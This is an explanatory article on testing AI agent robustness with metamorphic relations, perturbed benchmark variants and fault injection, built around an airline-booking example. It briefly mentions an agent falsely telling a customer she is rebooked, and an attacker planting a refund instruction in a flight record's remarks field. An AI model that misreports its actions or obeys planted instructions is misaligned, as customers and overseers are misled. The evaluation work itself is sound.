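# Testing the robustness of AI agents with metamorphic relations, perturbed benchmarks and fault injection

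## What agent robustness tests are and where they come from

An agent robustness test measures whether an AI agent still completes a task after a tester changes the conditions around it in a way that should not matter. An agent is a language model that pursues a task over many steps by calling tools, which are functions that read or change something outside the model, such as a search of a flight database or a command that edits a file. The software around the model, called its scaffold, runs the model in a loop, holds the context, passes on tool calls and handles errors. Developers mostly compare agents on benchmarks, which are fixed collections of tasks with a scoring rule. In most benchmarks, each task has one wording, one set of data and tools that work. In real use, customers phrase the same request in many ways, someone renames a database field, or a booking service times out. Robustness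 tests introduce such disturbances under controlled conditions so that testers can count the resulting failures.

The methods derive from two techniques in ordinary software engineering, metamorphic testing and fault injection. Metamorphic testing, which three computer scientists in Melbourne and Hong Kong proposed in 1998, is a way to judge a program by comparing related runs. Fault injection, which goes back to hardware experiments in the 1970s, means deliberately breaking a component to see what the rest of the system does. Both need some adapting for agents, because an agent's behaviour can differ between runs even when nothing around it has changed.

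### The parts of a task

*ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025) defines an agent's task as a request in plain language, a starting state, a set of tools, and a verifier. The verifier is a function that takes the states before and after the run and returns 1 for success and 0 for failure.

For example, an airline might use an agent to change bookings. The request is a message from a customer, Ana: "Please move my Tuesday flight to Denver to Thursday morning, on whatever is cheapest." The starting state is the airline's database, with Ana's booking on the Tuesday flight and two Thursday-morning flights that still have seats, one at $180 and one at $240. The tools let the agent look up a booking, search for flights, change a booking and charge a card. The success check (Gupta's verifier) inspects the database afterwards and passes only if Ana holds one seat, on the $180 flight, and her card shows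 one charge.

Only the final state counts, so the agent can search twice or ask Ana a question first and still succeed. It fails if it tells Ana she is on the Thursday flight without having called the tool that moves her there. Checking the final state is therefore safer than checking the agent's last message, which could be false.

A clean run uses the task as written. A perturbation changes the request, the data, the tools or the interface without changing the correct outcome. A tester might have Ana write "I can't make Tuesday's Denver flight, put me on the cheapest one on Thursday before noon instead", or rename the database field `dep_date` to `departure_day`. The tester can also inject a fault, such as making the first flight search time out. In each of these versions, Ana should still end up on the $180 flight.

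Much of the experimental work builds on two benchmarks, tau-bench and SWE-bench. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) simulates customer service. A second language model plays the customer, the agent must follow a written company policy, and the check compares the final database with a goal state fixed in advance. *J-tau* (2026), a Japanese counterpart, describes how the benchmark now covers airline, retail and telecom tasks, and how in telecom the simulated customer has a separate set of tools that the agent must explain how to use.

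*SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) tests agents on repairing real code. It contains 2,294 problems from 12 popular Python projects on GitHub, each with the fix that the project accepted. The agent receives the problem report and the codebase and writes a patch. The patch succeeds if it passes the project's own tests, including at least one that failed before the original fix.

Both SWE-bench and tau-bench have had flawed tasks. *Repository Structure-Aware Training Makes SLMs Better Issue Resolver* (2024) reports that SWE-bench contained vague problem descriptions and tests so specific that they could reject a good patch, and that OpenAI worked with the benchmark's creators on a revised set, SWE-bench Verified, to address these problems. *J-tau* reports that tau-bench, even after revisions, has tasks that nobody can solve or that have no single determinate answer. These flaws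 carry over to robustness tests built on the same tasks. If no agent could pass the original task, a failure on the altered version gives no information about robustness.

### What a single success rate leaves out

Suppose the booking agent completes 90 of 100 tasks. That score covers only those 100 wordings, with that database and with tools that respond promptly. An agent could get the same score whether it handles any reasonable request for a Thursday flight or only the phrasing in the test file. For Gupta, the practical question is what share of bookings would succeed over 1,000 runs in which the same request is phrased in different ways and a service occasionally fails.

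Gupta measured a small version of this gap using 20 tasks in scheduling, travel, customer support and online shopping. He tested two scaffolds, one that alternates reasoning with tool calls and one that adds a round of self-criticism after failures. With Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash as the model, agents succeeded in 96.9% of runs on the original wording. When he paraphrased the requests, reordered their conditions, added irrelevant details and inserted mid-task corrections, the rate fell to 88.1%. With 160 runs at each level of rewording, the difference amounts to 14 additional failures across 20 short tasks, and the model is now several generations old. The result is evidence that the gap can exist, but it doesn't reliably show how large the gap is today. Gupta also advises teams to expect 70–80% in production from an agent that scores 90% on a benchmark. That advice goes beyond what the experiment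 shows, since every run took place in a simulation and he compared none of them with a deployed agent.

Another weakness of a fixed environment is that its answers can leak. In December 2025 the maintainers of a Princeton leaderboard, *TAU-bench Airline*, removed a set of results because one scaffold's file of worked examples contained tasks from the test. An agent that has seen the answers can score well in that environment, but its score doesn't indicate how well it would do in any other.

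### The oracle problem and metamorphic testing

Ana's task is easy to mark because its author decided beforehand where she should end up. Testers call any procedure that decides whether an output is right an oracle, and the oracle problem is that many programs have no practical oracle. *Metamorphic Testing* (Chen, Cheung and Yiu, 1998) takes this point from a 1982 paper by Elaine Weyuker on programs that nobody can test in the usual way. The 1998 paper's example is a program that finds the shortest path through a large network. A tester can easily confirm that the answer is a path, but has to solve the original problem again to confirm that no shorter one exists.

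Language model outputs are even harder to check, because a good summary or travel plan can take many forms. People could label outputs by hand, but Terragni (2026) points out in *From Untestable to Testable* that real confidence often requires tests on millions of inputs, and that annotators may disagree about which outputs are correct.

Chen and colleagues got round the problem by comparing runs with each other. Suppose a program computes sines to a hundred digits and the tester has no other source for those digits. Geometry still guarantees that sin(x) = sin(π − x), so the tester runs the program twice:

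```
sin(1.234)     = 0.943818...
sin(π − 1.234) = 0.943818...
```

If the two outputs differ by more than rounding error, the program is wrong somewhere, and the tester has learned this without knowing the sine of anything. The rule that links the runs is a metamorphic relation. In the general form that Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models*, give, a program computes a function f, and the relation R covers two or more inputs together with their outputs:

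R(x₁, …, xₙ, f(x₁), …, f(xₙ)), with n ≥ 2.

Here x₂ = π − x₁, and R requires that f(x₁) = f(x₂). The tester picks a source input, transforms it into a follow-up input, runs the program on both and checks whether R holds.

Satisfying R is necessary for correctness but not sufficient. A program that returns zero for every input, for example, satisfies the sine relation. A violation is therefore much stronger evidence than a pass, provided that the relation is true of the problem. Someone who knows the subject has to decide whether it is. Chen and colleagues used the relation that the shortest route from A to B in a network of two-way links is as long as the shortest route from B to A, but they warned that it fails when links run in only one direction.

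The 1998 report had a second purpose, which is closer to agent testing. Testers tended to set a test aside once the program had passed it, but Chen and colleagues argued that passed tests could be used to create new ones. They showed this with a faulty program that solves systems of linear equations. Given three equations in three unknowns, the program returned the correct solution, (0, 0, ⅓), so the obvious check of substituting those numbers back into the equations would have found no error. They then swapped the second and third equations, which does not change the solution. The program now reported that no solution existed, because of a mistake in the step that chooses which equation to work on next.

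A reworded request is the same kind of test. Ana's task already has a success check, so the tester doesn't need a relation to mark the original run. But the relation lets the tester add more tests with little extra work, because the same expected answer applies to every rewording that leaves the task unchanged. The tester compares the final state of the environment rather than the agent's words. When a task has no success check, such as writing Ana a summary of her trip, the tester has only the relation to judge the agent by.

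A violated metamorphic relation does not always indicate a fault. Terragni reports that his group collected 191 relations for language tasks from the research literature, implemented 36 of them and ran about 560,000 tests on three models, GPT-4, LLaMA 3 and Hermes 2. On average, 18% of the tests ended in a violation. The group examined 937 violations by hand and found that only about 62% were real faults. The rest were false alarms, for example because a paraphrase had changed the meaning or because the two outputs differed but were both acceptable. Comparing databases instead of text avoids much of the problem with differing outputs, since a booking is either on the $180 flight or not, but a paraphrase that changes the request can still cause a false alarm.

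### From broken circuits to chaos engineering

Metamorphic relations deal with changes that should make no difference, whereas fault injection began as a way to test backup and recovery mechanisms, which sit idle until something fails. Real failures are rare and hard to recreate, so engineers cause them deliberately. *Fault Injection Techniques and Tools*, a 1997 survey by Hsueh, Tsai and Iyer, describes probes that force the wrong voltage onto a chip's pins, heavy-ion radiation that flips bits inside it, and programs that overwrite memory or registers while other software runs. Engineers used Messaline, a French tool, on the interlocking system of a computerised railway. At Chalmers University in Sweden, researchers put a two-processor computer in a vacuum chamber, exposed one processor to radiation and kept the other as a reference, so that any difference between the two revealed an error.

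Hsueh and colleagues stated that injecting faults shows what a system does after something breaks, but can't measure the average time between failures, because the experimenter chooses when to break things. Likewise, a test that makes the booking agent's flight search time out can reveal that the agent books Ana twice, but not how often searches time out.

Netflix moved the practice from the laboratory to a running business. Netflix (2011) described Chaos Monkey, a program that switched off the company's own live servers at random during working hours, while engineers stood by. Netflix compared this to puncturing your own tyre in the driveway every Sunday to make sure you can change it on a motorway at night. Other tools followed or were planned, including Latency Monkey, which added delays to the messages between services, similar to those an agent faces when a tool responds slowly.

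In *Chaos Engineering*, Basiri, Behnam and colleagues (2017) made these practices a named discipline and noted that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Facebook were doing similar things. They observed that programmers are tempted to test the "happy path", in which nothing goes wrong, and cited a study in which 92% of catastrophic system failures came from mishandling non-fatal errors. An agent benchmark whose tools never fail also tests a happy path, leaving much of the scaffold's error handling untested.

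A large distributed system has no complete specification to check its behaviour against, so Netflix's engineers watched a single outward sign of health, the number of customers who start a video each second. *Principles of Chaos Engineering*, last updated in 2019, describes the resulting procedure as a controlled experiment in which engineers define normal output, introduce a realistic disturbance, and look for a difference between the disturbed group and a control group. Like Chen's method, this compares related runs, but with a broken server in place of a transformed input.

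### Robustness, consistency and resistance to attack

Robustness is an agent's success under changed conditions, as distinct from consistency, which is its success when the same task is repeated unchanged. Gupta measures the two separately and treats fault tolerance, the ability to cope with failing tools, as a third quantity. In the broader usage, robustness covers both reworded requests and broken tools.

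Two agents that each score 80% on a hundred tasks can differ widely in how consistently they succeed. One might complete the same eighty tasks every time, while the other has an 80% chance of completing any task on each attempt, and so completes a given task five times in a row only about a third of the time. Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k to measure this consistency. It is the probability that an agent succeeds in all of k independent runs of a task.

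An agent can be consistent without being robust, or robust without being consistent. An agent that always reads 05/06 as 5 June, when the airline's American customers mean 6 May, is consistent but not robust. An agent that completes seven runs in ten however the request is worded is robust to rewording, but it fails too often for an airline to use. A single mismatch between two runs is enough to show that the sine program has a fault, but an agent may succeed on the original request and fail on the reworded one by chance. Zheng and colleagues note that language models can give different outputs for identical inputs even at settings that should prevent this.

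Resistance to attackers is a separate property from robustness to ordinary variation, because an attacker chooses the input. Ordinary rewordings and timeouts occur regardless of the agent's weaknesses, so a tester can sample them to estimate how often the agent will fail. Someone who plants an instruction to refund a ticket in the remarks field of a flight record is looking for the worst case, and often wants a different outcome from the one the user asked for. An airline might accept a booking agent that mishandles one phrasing in a hundred, but an attacker who finds that phrasing can use it every time.

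## Writing metamorphic relations over the environment's final state

A tester could check a metamorphic relation by comparing the agent's messages, its tool calls or the environment's final state between runs. For a task like moving Ana's flight, the final state is the best choice.

An agent's messages can be false, and true ones vary in wording. Tool calls are closer to the outcome, but an agent may reasonably look up Ana's booking either before or after it searches for flights. In *Agent-Diff*, Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson (2026) object to scoring agents against an expected sequence of calls because it penalises other strategies that work equally well. A matching sequence also does not guarantee that the intended change took place.

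Relations over the final state also miss unauthorized reads, such as an agent opening another passenger's passport record, because reads don't change the database. To catch them, a tester has to log reads as part of the state or check the tool calls for this one kind of violation.

### Gupta's definition

Gupta calls a relation of this sort an action metamorphic relation and defines it as a pair (φ, ψ). The function φ turns one request into another, and ψ states how the final state should change as a result. In most cases ψ requires no change, which he writes as

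v(S_f, S₀) = v(S′_f, S₀)

Here S₀ is the starting state, S_f and S′_f are the final states after the original and altered requests, and v is the success check. Besides paraphrases and reordered conditions, his list of changes includes synonyms, split or merged instructions, and different date formats.

The equation compares verdicts, not final states, so an agent can satisfy it by failing both runs in different ways, for instance by booking Ana on the $240 flight in one and cancelling her trip in the other. It also misses any error that the success check misses. One of Gupta's sample tasks asks for the cheapest flight from London to Paris for a customer called Bob, with flights at $300 and $500. The check confirms that Bob has a reservation on the $300 flight, so an agent that books him on both flights passes. Comparing the full final states would reveal the extra reservation if the agent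 made it in only one of the two runs.

In this definition φ changes only the request. Many useful tests change the data instead, so φ must also act on the starting state. The second run then begins from its own starting state, S′₀, and ψ becomes a relation among all four states.

### Four relations for the flight task

The table gives four changes that a tester could make to Ana's task, in which the correct flight costs $180 and the alternative $240.

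| Change | Expected relation | A mistake that it can expose |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse the order of the flight records | Ana gets the same flight | The agent takes the first search result |
| Move every date one week later | Ana's new booking is also one week later | The agent relies on a date from somewhere other than the task |
| Add a valid Thursday-morning flight at $150 | The price paid does not rise | A longer list of results confuses the agent |
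| Add a booking for another customer, Ben | Ana gets the same flight and Ben's booking stays as it was | The agent finds bookings by route and changes the wrong one |

Reordering is the easiest change to justify, since the order of rows in a flight table has no meaning. But the tester should make sure the search tool doesn't sort its results. If it does, the agent sees the same list in both runs and the test checks nothing.

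The tester has to shift every date in the environment, including those of the flights, Ana's booking and the simulated clock that the agent uses to get the current date. A seven-day shift keeps the weekdays the same, so the tester doesn't have to edit "Tuesday" and "Thursday" in Ana's message, as a one-day shift would require. If the tester forgets to shift the clock, the agent may correctly reply that there are no flights this Thursday, and the test will record a failure caused by the tester's mistake. To compare the runs, the tester moves the dates in the second final state back by a week and checks that the result matches the first.

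The price relation requires only that the fare not rise, so an agent that ignores the new $150 flight and books Ana on the $180 one still satisfies it, despite choosing the wrong flight. In a task this small, the tester would do better to require the $150 flight. The inequality is useful when nobody knows the best answer, as with a six-city trip whose fare depends on the order of the stops, because adding an option cannot make the cheapest itinerary more expensive. Zheng and colleagues describe a related technique for models that turn questions into database queries, where one query's result should contain another's. For example, Thursday-morning flights must be a subset of Thursday flights.

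The tester uses Ben's record to check for side effects. This works best if Ben is easy to confuse with Ana, so the tester might give him a seat on the same Tuesday flight to Denver. The relation then requires that Ana's outcome match her outcome in the original run and that Ben's booking be identical before and after the agent's work.

### Comparing two databases

Two correct runs rarely leave identical databases, because each run creates new ID numbers and records the time of every change. Pysklo and colleagues handle this for single runs in a benchmark of 224 tasks on working copies of Slack, Box, Linear and Google Calendar. Software compares snapshots of every table from before and after the run and lists the rows that the agent added, deleted or modified. Each task specifies the required changes and the fields to ignore, such as `updated_at`. Any other change counts as a side effect,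 and the agent fails the task.

A tester can extend this to pairs of runs by listing the changes in each run against that run's own starting state. Ben's extra booking then doesn't appear as a difference, since it was there from the start. For Ana's task with the flight records reversed, the two lists might be:

```
Original order
  bookings  changed  B17      flight F32 → F58   updated_at 10:02:11
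  charges   added    ch_83f2  booking B17  $180  created_at 10:02:12

Reversed order
  bookings  changed  B17      flight F32 → F58   updated_at 10:05:40
  charges   added    ch_c019  booking B17  $180  created_at 10:05:41
```

The tester drops the timestamps, replaces each newly generated ID with a neutral label such as "new charge 1", and sorts the rows. The lists now match. Relabeling IDs is safer than deleting them, because IDs connect rows. Suppose the airline issues a new booking number with every change. The charge refers to that number, and without it the tester could not tell whether the agent had charged Ana's booking or Ben's.

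*Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation* (Liu and Lu, 2026) shows how many false alarms a comparison can raise without this cleaning. Liu and Lu replayed the recorded code from 71 failed runs in AppWorld, a set of simulated everyday apps that agents operate by writing code. No model took part, so each replay attempted exactly the same actions as the original. Even so, the printed output, database changes and verdict all matched the original in only 42 cases. Most mismatches were differences in text about when a login token expires. When Liu and Lu compared only the database changes and the verdict, 66 cases matched. The verdict alone matched in 70 cases, and the remaining case hit a resource limit before it could be compared.

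In the four cases where the databases differed, the differences included password-reset codes, which the simulator generates at random. Resetting the random number generator before every step made the database changes match in all four. If an environment allows this, the tester doesn't have to decide which random fields are safe to ignore.

Databases can also match when the environments differ. Liu and Lu found one case where two replays left the same rows but different login sessions, because AppWorld keeps its list of cancelled logins outside the database. They then ran a short program that logged out and tried to create a playlist with an earlier login token. The attempt succeeded after one replay and failed after the other. A tester therefore needs to find out what state the environment keeps outside the database before trusting a database comparison.

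Cleaning doesn't help when a task has several right answers. If both Thursday flights cost $180, reversing the order of the records may lead the agent to choose the other one, which would serve Ana equally well. The tester can change one price to break the tie, or compare the price paid and the conditions in Ana's request instead of the flight number. Harmless extra changes cause a similar problem. An agent that adds the note "changed at customer's request" to the booking would fail under Agent-Diff's rule, though the airline might find the note useful. Whoever writes the task has to decide in advance which extra changes to allow.

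### What ReliabilityBench found

Gupta's experiment is an early use of relations over final states to test agents. The main part of its 1,280 runs used 480 for each of two older models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o. Each model attempted 20 tasks at three levels of rewording, with and without injected faults, in two scaffolds, with two runs of each combination. The other 320 runs tested different types of fault separately.

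GPT-4o fell from 95.0% to about 88.8%, similar to Gemini's fall from 96.9% to 88.1%. Two models from different companies lost similar amounts, which is some reason to take the effect seriously. But the heavier rewording combined six kinds of change, and the published rates do not separate them, so a developer trying to fix the problem would not know whether to start with paraphrases or mid-task corrections. Half the runs behind each percentage also had injected faults, so even the 96.9% is not a fault-free rate.

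Several of Gupta's other conclusions depend on differences of only a few runs. He finds that the simpler scaffold copes better with rewording, but at the heavier level of rewording it succeeded in 72 of 80 runs, against 69 of 80 for the more complex one. He calls rate limits, where a service refuses requests that come too fast, the most damaging fault. With rate limits alone the agents succeeded in 75 of 80 runs, compared with 77 of 80 for a mixture of faults. With timeouts alone they succeeded in 79 of 80, a higher rate than in the main experiment on the original wording. Two runs per setting on 20 tasks are too few to rank scaffolds or faults.

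The paper also states that single-run success overestimates reliability by 20–40%, but its tables show no gap that large. The lowest point on its "reliability surface", which plots success against rewording and faults together, is 84.0%, about 13 points below the best. Gupta acknowledges that the experiment covers few models and only two repetitions. The experiment does show that a tester can automate relations of this kind cheaply, since all 1,280 runs cost about $10 in model fees.

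### Other families of relations

Rewording and reordering are only some of the options. Bhardwaj (2026), in *AgentAssay*, a framework for checking whether an agent has become worse after an update, sorts relations into four families:

- **Permutation:** changing the order of retrieved documents, or of the tools in the agent's list, should not change the result.
- **Perturbation:** a little noise in the input should not change the verdict, and a harder task should not score higher on average than an easier one.
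- **Composition:** when one agent passes a correct result to another, the second should succeed at some minimum rate, and replacing the first agent with an equivalent one should not change the verdict.
- **Oracle:** the output should respect known constraints, such as a file format or a word limit, and for some tasks repeating the work should change nothing.

Bhardwaj writes the last of these, idempotence, as A(A(x)) ≈ A(x), where A is the agent and x its input. This relation works well for final states. The tester sends Ana's message a second time, starting from the database the first run left, and checks that she still holds one seat and has paid once. The test is simple, and it is realistic because customers resend messages when a reply is slow.

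Some of the other entries are ordinary checks labeled as metamorphic relations. Checking an output's format requires only that output, whereas a metamorphic relation needs at least two inputs. The composition rule about passing on a correct result requires a success check for each agent, which metamorphic testing is supposed to make unnecessary.

There is also no evidence yet about which families of relations find faults. Bhardwaj used 750 runs for metamorphic analysis, covering five models and three scenarios. He reports the token use, cost and response times of his runs but no violation rates, so his families are best treated as ideas for tests.

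### When there is no final state to compare

Some tasks end in an answer and change nothing in the environment. *Semantic Invariance in Agentic AI* (de Zarzà, de Curtò and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 19 such problems in science and mathematics. The models had no tools, so they were not agents in the sense used here. The study applied eight transformations to each problem. One left the problem unchanged, to measure ordinary variation. The others paraphrased it, reordered its facts, expanded it, shortened it, framed it as an academic exercise, framed it as a business case, or added a contrast with a different scenario.

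To score an answer, the researchers converted it and a reference solution into numerical vectors and measured how similar the vectors were, with 1 meaning the same direction. They counted an answer as stable if a transformation changed this score by less than 0.05. The most stable model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, was stable in 79.6% of cases, but its average score was 0.514. Hermes-4-70B had the highest average score, 0.667, but was stable in 50.7% of cases. An agent can be stable without answering well, for example by making the same mistake every time.

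By the study's own stability figures, the larger model was more stable in two of the three model families tested at two sizes, contrary to the study's main claim that larger models are less robust. The larger Hermes model was stable in 67.1% of cases, against 50.7% for the smaller, and the larger gpt-oss model in 64.5%, against 27.0%. The smaller model was more stable only in the Qwen3 family. Each model answered each version only once, at a setting that makes answers vary.

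The scoring is a bigger weakness, because two solutions can share almost all their wording but differ in the final number, and two correct solutions can take different routes. The contrast transformation lowered scores for every model, but the researchers describe it as a control that does not strictly preserve meaning, so a lower score there may mean the model responded sensibly to a different question. A tester who has to work with text should at least extract the final answer and compare that.

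Relations can be much more precise when the answers have a logic of their own. Xu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *MetaSpace*, tested models that control embodied agents, meaning agents with a physical or simulated body, such as a household robot, a robotic arm or a drone. They took images from recorded runs in simulators and asked the models about directions, distances and sizes. Six relations then had to hold among the answers:

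- **Transitivity:** if B is east of A and C is north of B, then C is northeast of A.
- **Symmetry:** if the kettle is east of the window, the window is west of the kettle, and the distance is the same both ways.
- **Contradiction:** a model cannot accept two different directions or distances for the same pair of objects.
- **Triangle inequality:** the direct distance between two points cannot exceed the length of a detour through a third.
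- **Size and depth:** an object that looks twice as large in one image as in another should be half as far away.
- **Size ratio:** the ratio between two objects' real sizes should stay the same from one image to the next.

Symmetry and transitivity resemble the date shift in Ana's task because the right answer changes predictably. Across 30,300 tests, six models from 2025 or earlier, including GPT-5, averaged between 0.44 and 0.52 on a scale where 1 means no violations. Five people who took a tenth of the tests averaged 0.96, which shows that the relations are fair. If people had also scored low, confusing images or badly chosen rules might have explained the models' low scores.

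Xu and colleagues argue that judging agents by task success hides errors like these. In one example, an agent 1.7 metres tall judges a 2-metre doorway to be 1.8 metres high and still gets through. They asked five reviewers which of the errors found by MetaSpace and five other benchmarks were meaningful. Of the 1,080 errors the reviewers confirmed, MetaSpace had found 988 and a benchmark that relies on task success had found 35. The comparison somewhat favours MetaSpace, because the reviewers also counted errors that did no harm in the run but might do so elsewhere, which a check on the outcome cannot detect. Similarly, an airline's agent can misunderstand something and still make the correct booking. The same misunderstanding could cause an error when the next customer's request is slightly different, and varying the task is a way to find that out.

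### What a violation proves

Suppose the agent books Ana on the $180 flight when the records are in their original order and on the $240 flight when they are reversed. If the relation holds for the task, at least one run is wrong. The relation doesn't generally show which one, although the success check does here. The price relation is more informative, because if Ana pays more after the tester adds a flight, the second run must be wrong. The original flight was still available at the original price.

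A violation also does not show what caused it. The model may have taken the first flight on the list, or the scaffold may have cut the list short before passing it on. The difference may also be due to chance, since the agent might have chosen the $240 flight on a repeat of the original task.

False alarms depend heavily on how exact the relation is. Xu and colleagues checked 1,000 of MetaSpace's violations by hand and found only nine false alarms, all from the two relations about size, which need a numerical tolerance because nobody judges sizes perfectly. By contrast, Terragni's group could confirm only 62% of violations for text. This difference suggests that testers should prefer relations with a definite answer, such as which flight Ana is on, to relations that depend on a degree of similarity.

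A model can pass a metamorphic test while being consistently wrong. If it places A to the left of B and B to the right of A, it satisfies the symmetry relation even if both statements are false. For this reason, MetaSpace missed about 8.5% of the errors that the reviewers confirmed. The true share may be higher, since the reviewers only saw errors that at least one of the benchmarks had found.

An agent that always books the most expensive flight would likewise put Ana on the $240 flight in every version in the table, and satisfy all four relations. If the task has a success check, the tester can require both runs to succeed as well as agree. Without a success check, the tester can look for a relation that the suspected mistake would break. Here, the tester could raise the $240 fare to $300. The cheapest fare is still $180, so the price paid should stay the same, but an agent that always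 picks the most expensive flight would now pay $300.

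## Building perturbed variants of existing agent benchmarks

Testers need hundreds of altered tasks to measure how often agents violate metamorphic relations. The easiest way to get them is to edit an existing benchmark, which already supplies the tasks, tools and success checks.

### From a clean task to a matched pair

Testers generally follow these steps:

1. Pick seed tasks that have a definite correct outcome.
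2. Choose which part of each task to alter, such as the request or a tool's description.
3. Write an edit operator, which is a rule or a model prompt that makes the alteration.
4. Keep the original success check.
5. Run the same agent in the same scaffold on the clean task and on the variant, and compare the results as a pair.
6. Change one thing per variant, so that any difference has only one possible cause apart from chance.

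For Ana's task, one operator might rename a database field and another might add a paragraph about her holiday to her message. For SWE-bench, an operator could rename variables throughout a repository without changing the project's tests.

Only some tasks are suitable as seeds. *AgentRobustBench* (Zhou, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) drew on five tool-use benchmarks and kept only tasks with a valid and unique correct answer, which left 199. *SkillShift-Bench* (Chen, Zhou and Li, 2026) lists four things to hold fixed when altering a seed: the goal, the objects the task is about, the functions needed to complete it, and the criteria for success. In Ana's case, she must still want the cheapest Thursday-morning seat, her booking and both flights must still exist, the booking tool must still be able to move her, and the check must expect the same database. Someone then has to confirm that the variant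 is still the same task and that an agent can solve it.

Keeping the original success check is harder when an edit removes information. If Ana's message no longer mentions Thursday, the agent cannot know which day she wants and should ask her. *AgentPerturb* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2026) handles such variants by adding a step to the check. The agent must ask for the missing detail, which a simulated user then supplies, but the expected outcome stays the same.

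A perturbed variant can also easily change two things by accident. Some AgentPerturb variants put an error into the conversation that led up to the request. APEX-Agents, one of AgentPerturb's two source benchmarks, has no such conversations, so a language model generates one and then adds the error. If the clean run has no conversation, the two runs differ in both the error and the extra text. A third run with the generated conversation but no error would separate the two effects.

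### Schemes for choosing what to alter

Without a scheme, testers tend to write the edits that come to mind first, mostly typos and paraphrases. AgentPerturb crosses four targets with three types of change. The targets are the user's request, the procedures that the agent should follow, the context carried over from earlier interaction, and the tool contract, which consists of the tools' names, argument formats and descriptions. Information in each can be missing, redundant or incorrect. Applied to Ana's task, the twelve combinations might look like this:

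| Target | Missing | Redundant | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request | Ana leaves out the day she wants | Ana adds a story about an earlier trip | Ana writes "Dnever" |
| Procedures | The instructions skip the step of charging the card | The instructions include an old process for paper tickets | The instructions name a booking tool that does not exist |
| Carried-over context | The summary of an earlier chat omits Ana's booking number | The summary includes a complaint about lost luggage | The summary gives the wrong booking number |
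| Tool contract | The search tool's description omits the date field | The list has a second, useless search tool | The list has `search-flights`, but the server accepts only `search_flights` |

AgentRobustBench starts from a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard mathematical model of an agent that acts on an incomplete view of its surroundings. Zhou and colleagues sort 22 kinds of change by four parts of this model:

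- **Observation:** the text that the agent reads, which they alter with typos and paraphrases.
- **Action:** the tools that the agent can choose from, to which they add duplicates and near-duplicates.
- **Reward:** information about which tool is the better choice, such as its advertised cost or speed.
- **Transition:** what happens when a tool runs, including timeouts and refused requests.

The categories overlap. For example, a tool's advertised cost is text that the agent reads, so a change to it could also count as an observation change.

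*ToolRobustBench* (Zheng, Wu and Chang, 2026) sorts changes by whether they enter a tool call through the tool's interface, the user's request, the output the tool returns, or the runtime environment. It divides these four families into 14 subtypes, each with a light, medium and heavy version. The scoring is designed to find the earliest stage at which a call went wrong. With GPT-5.4-mini, for example, errors under altered interfaces began with the choice of tool. When the researchers listed a plain alias next to each obscure tool name, success rose from 21 of 30 tasks to all 30. On tasks with altered requests, telling the model to reason step by step about the tool's arguments left success at 21 of 30. The scoring had traced those failures to the choice of tool as well, so the instruction addressed the wrong step.

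*AgentNoiseBench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) more simply divides noise into user noise and tool noise. The categories come from large-scale logs of people using agents. User noise includes ambiguous and contradictory instructions, and tool noise includes failed calls and incomplete or false results.

The choice of scheme determines which weaknesses a test can find. AgentPerturb is the only one of the four with separate categories for procedures and earlier conversation, but when it perturbs tools, it changes what the agent reads about a tool, not the data the tool returns during a run. ToolRobustBench and AgentNoiseBench both alter returned data and find that such changes do more damage than changes to the request.

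### AgentPerturb's results

Xu and colleagues tested ten models, including GPT-5.6-Sol and Claude Opus 5, on 25 tasks from each of two benchmarks. APEX-Agents has tasks from investment banking, consulting and corporate law, and its grader gives partial credit. Toolathlon has long tasks in everyday software, graded pass or fail. Each task had 12 variants, so each model made 300 perturbed runs per benchmark, all in the same scaffold.

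Every model scored lower on the variants of both benchmarks. The average score fell from 70.3 to 55.0 on APEX-Agents (a relative loss of 21.8%) and from 25.0 to 18.4 on Toolathlon (26.4%). The relative loss was larger on Toolathlon, but the absolute loss was larger on APEX-Agents, at 15.3 percentage points compared with 6.6.

A model's score on the clean tasks was a poor predictor of how many points it lost on the perturbed ones. Hunyuan-3-High and Qwen3.8-Max both scored 64.0 on clean APEX-Agents tasks, but Hunyuan fell to 54.1 and Qwen to 36.4. Models that scored higher on a general performance index tended to lose less, but with ten models the trend was not statistically significant.

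The figures for individual models are uncertain because each model attempted each clean task only once. GLM-5.2 had the largest relative loss on Toolathlon, 55.6%, but its clean score of 16% represents only four of the 25 tasks. If it had failed one more clean task by chance, the same perturbed score of 7.1% would have meant a loss of about 41%. The 95% confidence interval for its clean score is about 6% to 35%, which includes the perturbed score. The researchers also used only the 25 of 79 Toolathlon tasks for which they could finish the clean runs and all 12 variants within their computing budget, so the tasks were not a random sample.

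The evidence for an overall decline is much stronger, since all ten models scored lower on both benchmarks. A few individual drops are also too large to attribute to a lucky clean run, such as DeepSeek-V4-Flash's fall from 88.0 to 47.0 on APEX-Agents.

Models that held up well on one benchmark did not tend to hold up well on the other. When the ten models are ranked by relative loss on each benchmark, the two rankings have a correlation of about 0.05, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. Kimi-K3 had the smallest loss on APEX-Agents, 2.5%, but lost 28.1% on Toolathlon. Xu and colleagues conclude that teams should measure robustness in the setting where they plan to use an agent. This advice is sensible, but measurements this noisy would produce a low correlation even if some models were more robust everywhere.

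The most damaging changes also differed between APEX-Agents and Toolathlon. Five models had separate scores for every combination of target and type. On APEX-Agents, procedures were the most damaging of the four targets to alter, and redundant information was the most damaging of the three types of change, but several combinations were almost equally harmful. On Toolathlon, information missing from the user's request did far more damage than anything else. An agent may have to ask for the missing information, so part of this loss probably comes from agents that carry on without asking.

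One APEX-Agents failure shows how this happens. The task was to calculate how much value an acquisition would add, using the formula (X − Y) × Z, where X is the ratio of the buyer's market value to its earnings, Y is the same ratio for the purchase, and Z is the target company's earnings. With X = 17.1, Y = 4.5 and Z = $466 million, the answer is $5,871.6 million. The variant removed X from a plan in the earlier conversation, but the figure still appeared twice in a slide deck the agent could open. The agent searched the deck only for the earnings figure, multiplied 4.5 by 466 and reported $2,097 million.

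The researchers then read 30 cases in which DeepSeek-V4-Flash had succeeded on the clean task and failed on a variant. In 27 of them, the model's written reasoning contained no remark that a value or conclusion might be wrong. Each version was run only once, so some of the 30 failures may be due to chance rather than the edit.

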